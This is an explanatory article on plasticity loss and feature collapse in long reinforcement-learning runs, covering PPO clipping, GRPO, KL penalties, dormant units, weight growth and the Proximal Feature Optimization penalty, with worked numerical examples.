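# Plasticity loss and feature collapse during long reinforcement learning of language agents

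## What do plasticity, features and trust region mean in the training of a language agent?

Plasticity is how well a neural network can learn something new within a fixed amount of training. Long training can reduce it. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained standard networks on image-recognition and reinforcement-learning problems that kept changing. The networks gradually got worse at learning until they learned no better than a shallow network.

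Language agents are large language models that work through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more probable. If a long RL run damages the network, later training, including safety training, might work less well. Most of the evidence for such damage comes from small networks that play video games or steer simulated robots. How far this evidence applies to language models is much less settled.

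### One update

A prompt might ask the agent to buy a particular lamp on a simulated shopping site. The model writes some reasoning and a search command, the site returns a page, and the model reads it and writes the next command. This continues until the model buys something or gives up. One complete attempt, with all its tokens, tool calls and observations, is called a trajectory. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a chain x(1), y(1), x(2), y(2) and so on, where x(k) is what the model reads at turn k and y(k) is what it writes. Training adjusts only the probabilities of the y parts and takes the web pages as given.

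The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. The policy picks each token at random according to these probabilities, so eight attempts at the lamp task produce eight different trajectories. A program checks each trajectory and awards 1 for the right lamp and 0 for anything else.

Suppose two of the eight succeed, so the mean reward is 0.25. A trajectory's advantage is its reward minus this baseline, so each success gets 0.75 and each failure gets -0.25. A gradient step then adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens in successful trajectories more probable and those in failed ones less probable, in proportion to the advantages. In the simplest schemes, every token in a trajectory shares one advantage. A pointless search in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the click that bought the lamp, and only averaging over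 many attempts separates the useful steps from the useless ones.

If all eight attempts succeed, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. Every advantage is also 0 if all eight fail. Wang and colleagues describe training recipes that discard such groups and sample again. A run can therefore stall because its tasks have become too easy or are still too hard, even when nothing is wrong with the network.

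### The clipped objective and the trust region

Gathering trajectories is expensive, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps on the plain objective often led to "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy, PPO, maximises this instead:

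L(θ) = E_t [ min( r_t(θ) · A_t , clip( r_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε ) · A_t ) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, E_t for the average over all tokens t in the batch, and A_t for the advantage. The probability ratio r_t(θ) is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the policy that gathered the data, so it starts at 1. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2.

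Suppose a token in a successful trajectory had probability 0.10 when the agent produced it, and its advantage is 0.75. Raising the probability to 0.12 brings the ratio to 1.2 and the token's term to 0.9. If the probability rises further, the term stays at 0.9, so the token no longer contributes any gradient. For a token with advantage -0.25, the term goes flat once the ratio has fallen to 0.8. But if that token's probability has risen, for instance to a ratio of 1.5, the minimum is the unclipped value, -0.375, and the gradient still pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes a token's gradient only when its probability has moved past the limit in the direction its advantage favors. Gradients from other tokens can still carry the probability past that limit, which is how the safeguard fails when features collapse.

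The new policy needs to stay close to the old one because the batch records only what happened when the old policy acted. A policy that behaves differently will reach pages the old one never opened, and the batch holds no information about what happens from there. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the unclipped objective is a first-order approximation of the true improvement, so its value and slope match those of the true improvement only where the two policies coincide. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to that point for the approximation to be reliable. In one worst-case bound they derive for language models, the possible error grows roughly with the square of the trajectory's length and with the square of the largest shift in any next-token distribution. Agent trajectories are long, so this bound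 can be large, though typical runs may do far better than the worst case.

Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged -0.39, which was negative because of a very low score on one task, a running "half cheetah". The policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, so they were far smaller than a language model.

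### GRPO and the reference policy

PPO usually takes its baseline from a second network, the value network, which learns to predict how much reward will follow from each point in a trajectory. For a language model, this network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value network and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, as in the lamp example. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped expression, and Qi and colleagues count it as a PPO variant. Because the baseline comes only from the other attempts, GRPO runs often draw many more samples per prompt, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The *DeepSeekMath* run drew 64 per prompt.

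The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the lamp example the standard deviation is 0.43, which turns 0.75 and -0.25 into 1.73 and -0.58. A single success among eight attempts would get 2.65, so rare successes count for more.

The full objective also subtracts, for each token, β times an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy. The reference policy is a stored copy of the model, usually from before RL began. The estimate is ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If a token's probability has doubled from 0.25 to 0.5, ρ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.19. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, which makes the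 penalty for this token less than 0.01, compared with advantages of around 1. The penalty is small, but it applies to every token, even in groups where all attempts succeed and the advantages are zero.

Clipping limits change relative to the policy that gathered the current batch, while the KL penalty discourages drift from a fixed reference. Because the batch-gathering policy changes during training, a thousand updates can each stay within the clipping limit and still add up to a large change. Only the KL penalty resists this total drift. In the *DeepSeekMath* run, clipping had no effect because each batch was used for a single update, so the probability ratio between the current policy and the one that gathered the batch was always 1. The paper's iterative version of GRPO also changes the reference, replacing it with the current policy at the start of each round.

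When Wang and colleagues added the penalty to GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the success rate was 18 points higher than with the same set-up without it. Other groups leave the penalty out, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics. In such runs, nothing in the objective ties the policy to its starting point.

### Features and their rank

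A language model's features are the activations of its last hidden layer, which form a long vector for each position in the text. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) use the word in the same sense for the PPO agents they study in *No Representation, No Trust*. The output layer computes the next-token probabilities from the feature vector alone, so two situations with the same features get the same probabilities, even if they call for very different actions.

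The feature vectors for a batch of N inputs form a matrix with N rows and one column per feature. Its feature rank measures how many independent directions those vectors actually use. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) explains that when the rank is low, the network may map dissimilar states to similar vectors, which makes it harder to learn different responses to them. Feature collapse is the extreme case, in which the network can barely distinguish between inputs.

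A plain count of directions is a poor measure, because a direction with a trace of noise in it counts as much as one that carries most of the variation. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a graded alternative. Let p_k be the share of the features' total variance that lies along direction k. Then

effective rank = exp( − Σ p_k ln p_k )

Two directions that each hold half of the variance give a value of 2. If their shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the value falls to 1.38 because one direction holds most of the variance. The value ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along a single line, to the number of features, when the variance is spread evenly.

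Papers measure rank in different ways. Moalla and colleagues apply the same formula to the singular values of the feature matrix, which correspond to square roots of variances, and this gives 1.75 for the 0.9 and 0.1 example. Their main figures instead use the smallest number of directions that together hold 99 per cent of the variance, which is 2 for this example. Klein and colleagues use "effective rank" for a different threshold count. When Moalla and colleagues compared five such measures over their training runs, the average correlations lay between 0.51 and 0.99. Trends within one paper are therefore usually trustworthy, but the difference between a rank of 40 in one paper and 60 in another may not be meaningful.

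A low rank is not bad in itself, because some compression helps a network to generalise. Moalla and colleagues concede that it is hard to say where useful compression becomes harmful blurring.

### Four kinds of failure

Plasticity loss, forgetting, entropy collapse and feature collapse can all make a run's reward curve flatten or fall, so they are easy to confuse.

Forgetting is the loss of something already learned. For example, an agent trained for months on code may translate French worse than it used to. Plasticity loss is a decline in the ability to learn, so the model needs more training than before to acquire a new skill, or never becomes as good at it. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) makes the same distinction. It defines plasticity loss as a smaller improvement than the model would once have made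 from the same fixed amount of training on new data. An agent that has lost its French but relearns it quickly has therefore forgotten a lot without losing plasticity.

The definition needs a point of comparison. Klein and colleagues compare the long-trained network with a freshly initialised one that gets the same training on the same final task. For a language model, a random network is hardly a fair comparison because pretraining gives such a large advantage. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues instead compare each model with an earlier checkpoint of itself.

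Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs, and entropy collapse means that the policy has narrowed to very few. The eight attempts at the lamp task then come out nearly identical and earn the same reward, so they produce no advantages and learning stops. The same weights might still learn well from example answers supplied by someone else. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) describes this narrowing as typical of RL on single-turn reasoning problems. In the paper's agent runs on shopping and household tasks, entropy instead fell at first and then surged repeatedly.

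Feature collapse takes place inside the network and can coincide with high entropy. In the collapsed game-playing agents that Moalla and colleagues examined, the policy assigned the same, nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. From the entropy curve alone, these agents would have appeared to be exploring broadly.

Feature collapse and plasticity loss are the hardest pair to separate because they often occur together in small networks, but they are distinct. Klein and colleagues treat low rank as one of several symptoms of networks that have lost plasticity, alongside growing weights and inactive units. They also cite work on RL from stored data in which the link between rank and performance depended on the learning rate and the activation function. A falling rank in a language model is therefore a reason to test its plasticity, but it doesn't establish that plasticity has been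 lost.

### Why the data keep changing

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers and can use one fixed dataset throughout. In RL, the policy produces its own training data, so updating the policy changes the data even if the prompts, tools and checking program stay the same. This is called non-stationarity.

The inputs change first. An agent that has learned to open product pages starts reading pages it seldom saw before. Li and colleagues found that the share of properly formed tool calls rose sharply in the first steps of training. *DeepSeekMath* tested how much this kind of change matters by comparing training on successful answers from the current policy with training on those from the initial model. The two worked about equally well at the start, but the current policy's answers were clearly better to train on in the later stages.

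The learning targets change too. When two attempts in eight succeed, a success has an advantage of 0.75. Once seven in eight succeed, the same trajectory has an advantage of only 0.125, while a failure has an advantage of -0.875. Training therefore shifts from teaching the agent how to succeed to teaching it how to avoid its remaining mistakes.

Klein and colleagues consider the evidence that non-stationarity contributes to plasticity loss overwhelming, but the precise mechanism unclear. Much of that evidence comes from agents whose value networks learn partly from their own earlier predictions, so their training targets shift. GRPO has no value network and therefore lacks this source of shifting targets. Non-stationarity is also not strictly necessary for plasticity loss, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found signs of it in language models trained on an unchanging mixture of languages.

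## How was it found that long training can weaken a network's ability to learn?

Much of the modern work on plasticity loss began with agents that play Atari video games. Many of them, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), train a value network to predict how much reward will follow each possible action, and mostly take the action with the highest prediction. The target for each prediction is the reward just received plus the network's own prediction for the next screen. This is called bootstrapping, and it means the targets change as the network trains. The agent also stores its past moves in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly.

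Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the feature rank of such networks. When they trained on stored Atari games, often only 20 to 100 of the 512 feature directions were still active at the end, and scores generally fell along with the rank. A dataset four times as large did not prevent this. To find out why, they changed one thing at a time on a small grid-world task. The rank still collapsed when each round of fitting started from a fresh random network, but not when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the rewards that actually followed. This points to bootstrapping as the cause and suggests that a collapse can pass from one network to the next through the targets alone.

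Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, directly measured networks' ability to learn, rather than using feature rank as a proxy. They trained a network on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to reproduce the outputs of a second network with random weights. They then replaced the second network with a new random one and continued training from the current weights, using 30 targets in all and the same amount of training for each. Smaller networks fitted later targets less and less well, while networks with around a million parameters improved. The effect was modest in Atari agents, where later checkpoints were, on average, somewhat worse at fitting random targets in most games.

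Larger networks clearly lose less plasticity, which matters for any comparison with language models. But when Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) widened image networks to the limit of one GPU's memory in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, they still found some plasticity loss on simple tasks.

An agent that stops improving may also have gathered bad data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to run. An agent that made nine updates per step of experience performed poorly. A new agent that started with the failed agent's data learned quickly, so the problem was the trained network and not the data. In a more extreme test, they made 100,000 updates on an agent's first 100 data points and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost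 a million further steps of experience.

Nikishin and colleagues blamed overfitting to early experience, which they named the primacy bias. Later work has weakened that explanation. Klein and colleagues cite work in which normalising the value network's features let agents that were overtrained early match agents that were not. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three robot-control tasks and found that plasticity loss was strongest early in training. In the hardest settings, the main failure was diverging value estimates. Some of the damage reported in this literature therefore happens quickly and has little to do with the length of the run.

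Dohare and colleagues showed that the problem was not limited to agents like these, which all learned from bootstrapped values and a replay buffer. They drew pairs of classes from the ImageNet image collection and trained one network on thousands of two-way tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses. The tasks did not get harder, so falling accuracy meant that the network was learning less well. It classified up to 88 per cent of images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network at every learning rate shown. In a more conventional set-up, an 18-layer network received the 100 classes of another image collection five at a time and kept all its old data. Up to 40 classes, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than that of a network trained from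 scratch.

They also tested PPO on a simulated ant that had to walk. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, PPO did worse after each change. With constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Only the policy and the data it produced had changed in that run, not the environment. According to Klein and colleagues, *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found that PPO also got worse as its data was made to change more, and that its weights grew as this happened.

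### Units that stop firing

Most of these networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero and passes back no gradient, so training stops changing its incoming weights. Such a unit is called dead, and it can become active again only if earlier layers happen to shift its inputs.

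Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined a broader category. The score of unit i in a layer of H units is

s_i = E|h_i| / [ (1/H) Σ_k E|h_k| ]

where h_i is the unit's output and E is the average over a sample of inputs. The unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. If the units of a layer have an average output of 0.4 and one unit averages 0.02, that unit's score is 0.05. It is dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.025.

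The share of dormant units in DQN agents rose steadily during training. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed but rose when the labels were shuffled during training, with a jump at each shuffle. The number also rose in agents that learned from a fixed store of games, which suggests that changing targets matter more than changing inputs. Removing the dormant units did not hurt the agents' scores, but a network with many dormant units was worse than a fresh one at learning to imitate a strong agent. The older network also differed from the fresh one in every other way that training changes a network, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dormancy.

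*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) examined how units die. Just after the labels change, the network is confident in answers that are now wrong, so the gradients are large. They mostly push the network to become less confident, which moves a unit's input sum in the same direction for every image. Many units die because their sums fall below zero for all images at once, and only some recover. Other units end up with a positive sum for every image. These still pass gradients, but they have become linear, so the network can represent fewer functions.

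### Growing weights and the effective learning rate

Weights tend to grow during long training. What this does depends on whether the network normalises its layers, which means subtracting the mean of a layer's outputs and dividing by their spread. Leaving bias terms aside, doubling the weights W of such a layer doubles its outputs, and the normalisation then cancels the doubling. The training error ℓ is therefore the same for any positive multiple of the weights:

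ℓ(cW) = ℓ(W), and so ∇ℓ(cW) = ∇ℓ(W) / c

Differentiating the first equation gives the second, which means that doubling the weights halves the gradient. Because only the direction of W affects the output, the effect of an update depends on its size relative to the size of the weights.

Suppose the weights have norm 10 and an update changes them by 0.01, a relative step of 0.1 per cent. If the norm doubles to 20 and the gradient halves as a result, plain gradient descent changes the weights by only 0.005, which is 0.025 per cent of the norm and a quarter of the original relative step. Adam, the standard optimiser in deep RL, divides the gradient by a running average of its size. Once that average has adjusted, the change is again 0.01, which is 0.05 per cent of the norm, or half the original relative step.

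Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, define the effective learning rate as the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights, which matches the Adam case. For plain gradient descent, the divisor should be the square of the norm. The growth itself comes from the same symmetry. Scaling the weights leaves the error unchanged, so the gradient has no component along them and each plain gradient step is at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, every such step makes the norm slightly larger. Unless something shrinks the weights again, learning slows down even though the nominal learning rate stays the same. (Klein and colleagues describe gradients that grow with the weights. That can happen in layers without normalisation, but in a normalised layer the gradients shrink.)

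In a 2024 study, Lyle and colleagues checked this by training several kinds of network for 15 million updates on images whose labels they kept randomising. In networks with normalisation, performance on new labels declined smoothly as the norm grew.

Weights can also grow unevenly. A weight matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, by factors called singular values, and it scales gradients passing back to earlier layers by the same factors. If learning a new task depends on a direction with a singular value of 0.01, earlier layers receive only a hundredth of the gradient in that direction. Kastner and colleagues built networks whose weight matrices had the same overall norm but different numbers of large singular values. Networks with fewer large singular values took more steps to learn a set of MNIST digits.

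### Sharper loss surfaces and stale averages

Training error can be pictured as the height of a landscape over all possible weights. Where the landscape curves sharply, a training step of the usual length overshoots. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues trained a network on a changing task and moved a copy of it by random steps of the same length. The landscape became sharper for both, but the largest eigenvalues grew much faster in the trained network, so moving away from the initial weights was not enough to explain the sharpening.

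In the same study, the researchers periodically copied a DQN agent and trained the copy on a probe task, fitting new random targets for 2,000 steps. In the learning curves they show, copies from later in training improved more slowly but did not get stuck at a higher plateau. One would expect this pattern if the loss landscape had become harder to navigate. Sharpness can't be the full explanation, though. Klein and colleagues report an Atari experiment in which an optimiser designed to find flat regions made the landscape much flatter, yet periodically resetting part of the network gave better scores despite far higher curvature.

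Adam can also destabilise training by taking oversized steps when the task changes. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With common settings, each update replaces 10 per cent of the first average but only 0.1 per cent of the second. If a change of task suddenly makes a steady gradient 100 times larger, the numerator grows much faster than the denominator, and after about ten updates the steps are more than six times their normal size. Lyle and colleagues observed this in a small network that had memorised random labels for MNIST images. When they randomised the labels again, Adam soon diverged and most of the ReLUs saturated. Updating the second average faster and using a larger constant in the denominator prevented this. The ant agents of Dohare and colleagues also did much better with a specially tuned Adam, although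 their performance still declined.

### Large and shifting targets

A value network's targets grow as the agent improves. If an agent earns 1 point per step and discounts future reward by 1 per cent per step, its value network must eventually predict values near 100. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues showed that training on large targets harms later learning even if the targets stay fixed during that training. They trained networks on MNIST images with random target numbers plus a constant offset, and then gave them new targets. The larger the offset had been, the worse the networks learned the new targets. One feature direction had come to represent the offset, and it was much larger than all the others. GRPO, which has no value network, avoids this problem too.

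Sudden changes do more harm than gradual ones. In the same study, the researchers randomised CIFAR-10 labels either all at once or a fraction at a time, keeping the total amount of change the same. Changing 1 per cent of the labels at a time did little harm, but changing 10 per cent at a time sped up the decline considerably. It is less clear how much changing targets matter in general. Klein and colleagues contrast Sokar and colleagues' results with Elsayed and Mahmood's argument that new labels should in theory require only a new output layer, which would make this a problem of forgetting.

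A replay buffer can also weaken the signal from new data. After k episodes, the newest one makes up only 1/k of the buffer, and Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* that its contribution to the gradient at the start of each round shrinks at the same rate. This effect should not carry over to PPO or GRPO in their usual form, since they discard each batch after use. The paper's second theoretical cause of plasticity loss is a drop in the rank of the matrix that describes how training on one example changes the outputs for others.

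### Why no single cause accounts for every case

The 2023 study by Lyle and colleagues examined four possible causes of plasticity loss in 128 DQN agents with different tasks, inputs and optimisers: the norm of the weights, their rank, the feature rank and the number of inactive units. None was consistently related to plasticity, as it would be if it were the cause. Each was positively correlated with plasticity in at least one setting and negatively in another. Larger weights, for example, went with greater plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 images but slightly less on MNIST. Most of the correlations were also weak.

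This means that none of these quantities explains every case, though each may still contribute. According to the 2024 study, growing weights can do harm without a consistent correlation because once all the units in a network have saturated, no gradients flow and the weights stop growing. The most badly damaged network may therefore not have the largest weights. The study also found that fixing one mechanism often left another able to cause harm, and that combined remedies worked much better.

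Some cases of plasticity loss are still unexplained. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly silences units during training, made plasticity loss worse, although it barely changed weight size, effective rank or the number of dead units. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026) traces plasticity loss to activation functions under which units' input sums keep drifting downwards. But blocking this proposed mechanism did not help a network with layer normalisation, which lost 10.7 points on a series of scrambled-digit tasks with the mechanism blocked and 10.5 without the block.

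Klein and colleagues now separate the causes of plasticity loss, such as changing data and large targets, from the problems they produce inside the network. They suggest that in value-based agents, large, moving targets could produce large gradients that make the weights grow, which would sharpen the loss landscape and cause other damage. They consider it unclear whether dormant units cause plasticity loss or only accompany it.

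The number of dead units is easy to compute, but it can be a misleading measure of plasticity loss. Lyle and colleagues often found plasticity loss in networks without saturated units, and a count of dead units misses those that have become linear. A network with many dead units can also still learn. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied agents whose first layers kept their random initial weights. Some reached expert play in Pong with only 3 to 8 of the next layer's 64 units alive, although they needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an ordinary agent to reach an average score of zero. Subtracting the average screen from every input left 59 to 63 units alive and made learning much faster. The game and the random layers were the same, so the low count had largely reflected Pong's bright, nearly constant background. In Breakout, Norton kept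 more units alive by dividing the learning rate of the layer after the random ones by 49, but the agents scored lower.

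## Why does clipping fail when a PPO agent's features collapse?

Clipping limits how far a PPO agent's policy can move on each batch, but it does not always prevent sudden collapse. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant with clipping, and it learned to walk and then lost the skill even though the floor stayed the same. Moalla and colleagues connect failures of this kind to the policy's features. When the features shrink to a few directions, an update computed on one state also changes the policy in other states, and clipping does not prevent this.

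They trained PPO agents on six Atari games and on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: an ant, a half cheetah, a humanoid and a hopper. The Atari policies were small convolutional networks with 512 features, and the robot policies had two hidden layers of 64 units. They tested both ReLU and tanh units on each robot, and ran every setting with five random seeds. The policy and value networks shared no weights in the main experiments, so damage to one could not spread directly to the other.

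The researchers strengthened the non-stationarity by increasing the number of epochs, or passes over each batch, using 4, 6 or 8 on Atari and 10, 15 or 20 in MuJoCo. Extra epochs fit the network more closely to data that the next batch will replace, much as extra updates per step did in the primacy-bias experiments. Changing the clipping limit ε would have been a poor substitute, because raising it did not consistently make collapse come sooner or later.

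### Falling rank and a constant policy

In every game and control task, the inputs to the last hidden layer's units (the pre-activations) grew during training. The policy's feature rank eventually fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight control tasks. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and with three of the four robots. More epochs made the pre-activations grow faster and the rank fall sooner, but agents playing the space shooter Phoenix collapsed even with the standard 4 epochs once the researchers extended training to 200 million steps.

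In Phoenix, the value network's rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so the value network did not cause the collapse. In Gravitar, where points are rare, the value network's rank collapsed before the policy's.

The collapsed Atari policies had high entropy but had the same action distribution in every state, because all the units in the feature layer were dead. The feature vector was zero whatever was on the screen, so the output layer returned only its bias terms, which gave every action nearly the same probability.

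### How an update on one state moves another

Clipping removes only a sample's own gradient. Because all states share the same weights, gradients from other samples can keep moving its probability past the limit.

The output layer shows how strong this effect is. It gives each action a a score equal to the dot product of the action's weights w_a and the state's features f(s), and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A gradient step on a sample from state X changes w_a by a multiple of f(X). The scores in another state Y therefore change by

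Δ score_a(Y) = η · g_a(X) · [ f(X) · f(Y) ]

where η is the learning rate and g_a(X) depends only on the sample from X: its advantage, its probability ratio and the action probabilities there. If the two feature vectors are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the step leaves Y alone. If they point the same way, the step pushes the scores in Y in the same direction as those in X. A network that uses many feature directions has room to keep most states nearly perpendicular. At rank 1, all feature vectors lie on one line and every update affects every state. The same formula holds for a language model's output layer, so one agent trajectory can interfere with another in this way too.

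*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) derives the corresponding result for all of a network's weights. In this version, the dot product is between the gradients of the network's outputs in the two states, and is called the neural tangent kernel.

Moalla and colleagues work through the extreme case of two states, two actions and a single feature that training cannot change. Suppose the feature is 1 in state X and 2 in state Y. In both states, the first action has probability 0.5 and a positive advantage, and ε is 0.2, so clipping should stop its probability at 0.60. With one feature and two actions, the probability is

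π(s) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −d · f(s) ) )

where d is the difference between the two actions' output weights. It starts at 0, and samples from both states push it up. Y reaches 0.60 when d is about 0.20, and its sample then stops contributing. X is only at 0.55 by that point, so its sample keeps raising d until X also reaches 0.60, at d = 0.41. By then, the probability in Y is 0.69, a ratio of 1.38. Clipping has removed each sample's gradient at exactly the right moment, yet the policy in Y has moved almost twice as far as the limit allows.

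The overshoot grows with the difference between the features. If the feature in Y is 5, the probability there reaches 0.88, a ratio of 1.77. An action that starts at a probability of 0.5 can't exceed a ratio of 2, but less likely actions can. If the action's probability in X starts at 0.40 and stops at 0.48, its probability in a state with feature 5 more than triples, from 0.12 to 0.40.

Features of opposite sign cause a different failure. If the feature is 1 in X and -2 in Y, raising the action's probability in one state lowers it in the other. The gradient from Y is stronger, so training settles with the action's probability near 0.60 in Y and 0.45 in X. The action has become less likely in X even though its advantage there was positive. This can happen with tanh units but not with ReLUs, whose outputs are never negative.

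*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) had already proved that clipped samples keep moving past the limit when the gradients of unclipped samples align with theirs. Moalla and colleagues add that the loss of feature directions is a reason to expect such alignment.

Their measurements fit this account. For each run, they averaged the probability ratios that had fallen below 1 − ε and compared these averages with the state of the features. In Phoenix, the two had no significant relation while the features were rich. When the rank had fallen to single digits and almost all units were dead, the average ratios were far lower. After a complete collapse, the ratios returned to the permitted range because the policy hardly changed any more. A monitoring tool that used only recent ratios could therefore report a collapsed agent as healthy.

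Healthy networks also show some interference between states. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that a single gradient update typically changed a DQN agent's preferred action in about 10 per cent of all states on Atari. Collapse seems to make this interference systematic. Moalla and colleagues suggest that poor features then weaken the trust region, and the resulting large policy changes can damage the features further.

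### Why the agent does not recover

A collapsed agent still collects varied data because its high-entropy policy tries many actions, but it can no longer learn from that data. If every unit in the feature layer is dead, only the output biases still receive a gradient. The output weights receive none because they multiply features that are all zero, and no gradient passes through the dead units to the earlier layers.

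Changing a bias makes an action more or less likely in every state at once. If moving left helps in half of the states and does equal harm in the other half, no change to its bias improves the objective. Moalla and colleagues saw this in training, where the gain in PPO's objective on each batch shrank towards zero around the collapse. Clipping doesn't help the agent recover, because the damaged policy generates each new batch and clipping only limits changes from that policy.

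They also measured plasticity directly, using the probe that Lyle and colleagues had applied to value networks. At regular intervals, they copied the policy and trained the copy to reproduce the action probabilities of a randomly initialised network, using the same training budget each time. The copy's final error is called capacity loss. It increased during training and rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed. A network whose units are all dead is bound to fail this test, so the increase before the collapse is more informative.

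### Keeping the features close to their old values

If drifting features are the problem, limiting the drift should help. Moalla and colleagues added a penalty called Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO) to PPO's loss:

L_PFO(θ) = E [ Σ_t ‖ h_θ(s_t) − h_old(s_t) ‖² ]

Here h_θ(s_t) is the vector of pre-activations in the last hidden layer for the state at step t, and h_old(s_t) is the same vector under the policy that gathered the batch. A second version of the penalty covers all the hidden layers. The penalty uses pre-activations because a dead ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. A penalty on outputs would not change if the input drifted from -3 to -10, and it would provide no gradient to reverse the drift.

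The researchers set the penalty's weight, without tuning, to the power of ten that made the penalty about as large as the clipped objective. This weight was 1 for the Atari version covering the last layer. They pooled the three epoch settings, giving 15 runs per game. In Phoenix and NameThisGame, PFO made the pre-activations smaller, reduced the number of dead units, raised the rank and lowered the capacity loss. Probability ratios also strayed much less from the permitted range. Performance no longer collapsed in either game, and the best scores improved slightly. PFO gave the most consistent improvements of all the methods they tried.

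This supports the claim that the features matter, but it does not isolate the effect of rank. The policy is computed from the features, so a penalty on feature changes also restrains the policy directly, and some of the improvement in the ratios may have nothing to do with rank. PFO can help prevent a collapse, but it does not repair clipping once the features have collapsed. In the two-state example, the features never change, so PFO's penalty would be zero and the overshoot would be just as large.

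Tang and Berseth's method, CHAIN, instead penalises changes in the network's outputs on a separate batch of states during the update. Because it acts on outputs, it could in principle also counter the overshoot in the two-state example. CHAIN reduced unintended output changes and improved PPO's learning in most of their tests.

### Shared layers and changes to Adam

Many PPO implementations let the policy and value networks share all layers except the last. When Moalla and colleagues did this, the effect depended on how often the game gave rewards. In Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, learning to predict them kept the shared features at a low but adequate rank. The worst runs improved, and the ratios strayed less from the permitted range. In Gravitar, where rewards are rarer, the shared features collapsed completely and performance collapsed too.

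Gravitar differs from the other games in more than its rewards, so the researchers also tested Phoenix with 90 per cent of its rewards hidden at random. Sharing layers had helped with the full rewards but was now harmful. They warn that this rule may not hold across different families of environments, such as Atari games and robots.

They also tried two changes to the Adam optimiser. One cleared its running averages after every batch. The other made the average of squared gradients update as quickly as the average of gradients, which guards against oversized steps after a sudden change. On Atari, both changes raised the feature rank and kept the ratios closer to their limits, and in some cases they improved performance. Neither reliably prevented collapse, and both gave poor results in Gravitar.

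### Replications and rival explanations

Moalla and colleagues reproduced the collapse with modified scripts from CleanRL, a separate PPO implementation, so a bug in their own code is an unlikely cause. In an independent test on a simulated four-legged walking robot, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (*Mind the Phase*, 2026) raised the number of epochs from 5 to 10, expecting this to damage the trust region. But the average feature rank rose by 10 to 35 per cent, depending on the network. Average gait reward barely changed in three of the five networks and fell in the other two.

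The two plain networks lost 7 and 13 per cent of their earlier reward, while the three with layer normalisation and residual connections stayed within 2 per cent of theirs. A higher rank therefore did not indicate a better policy.

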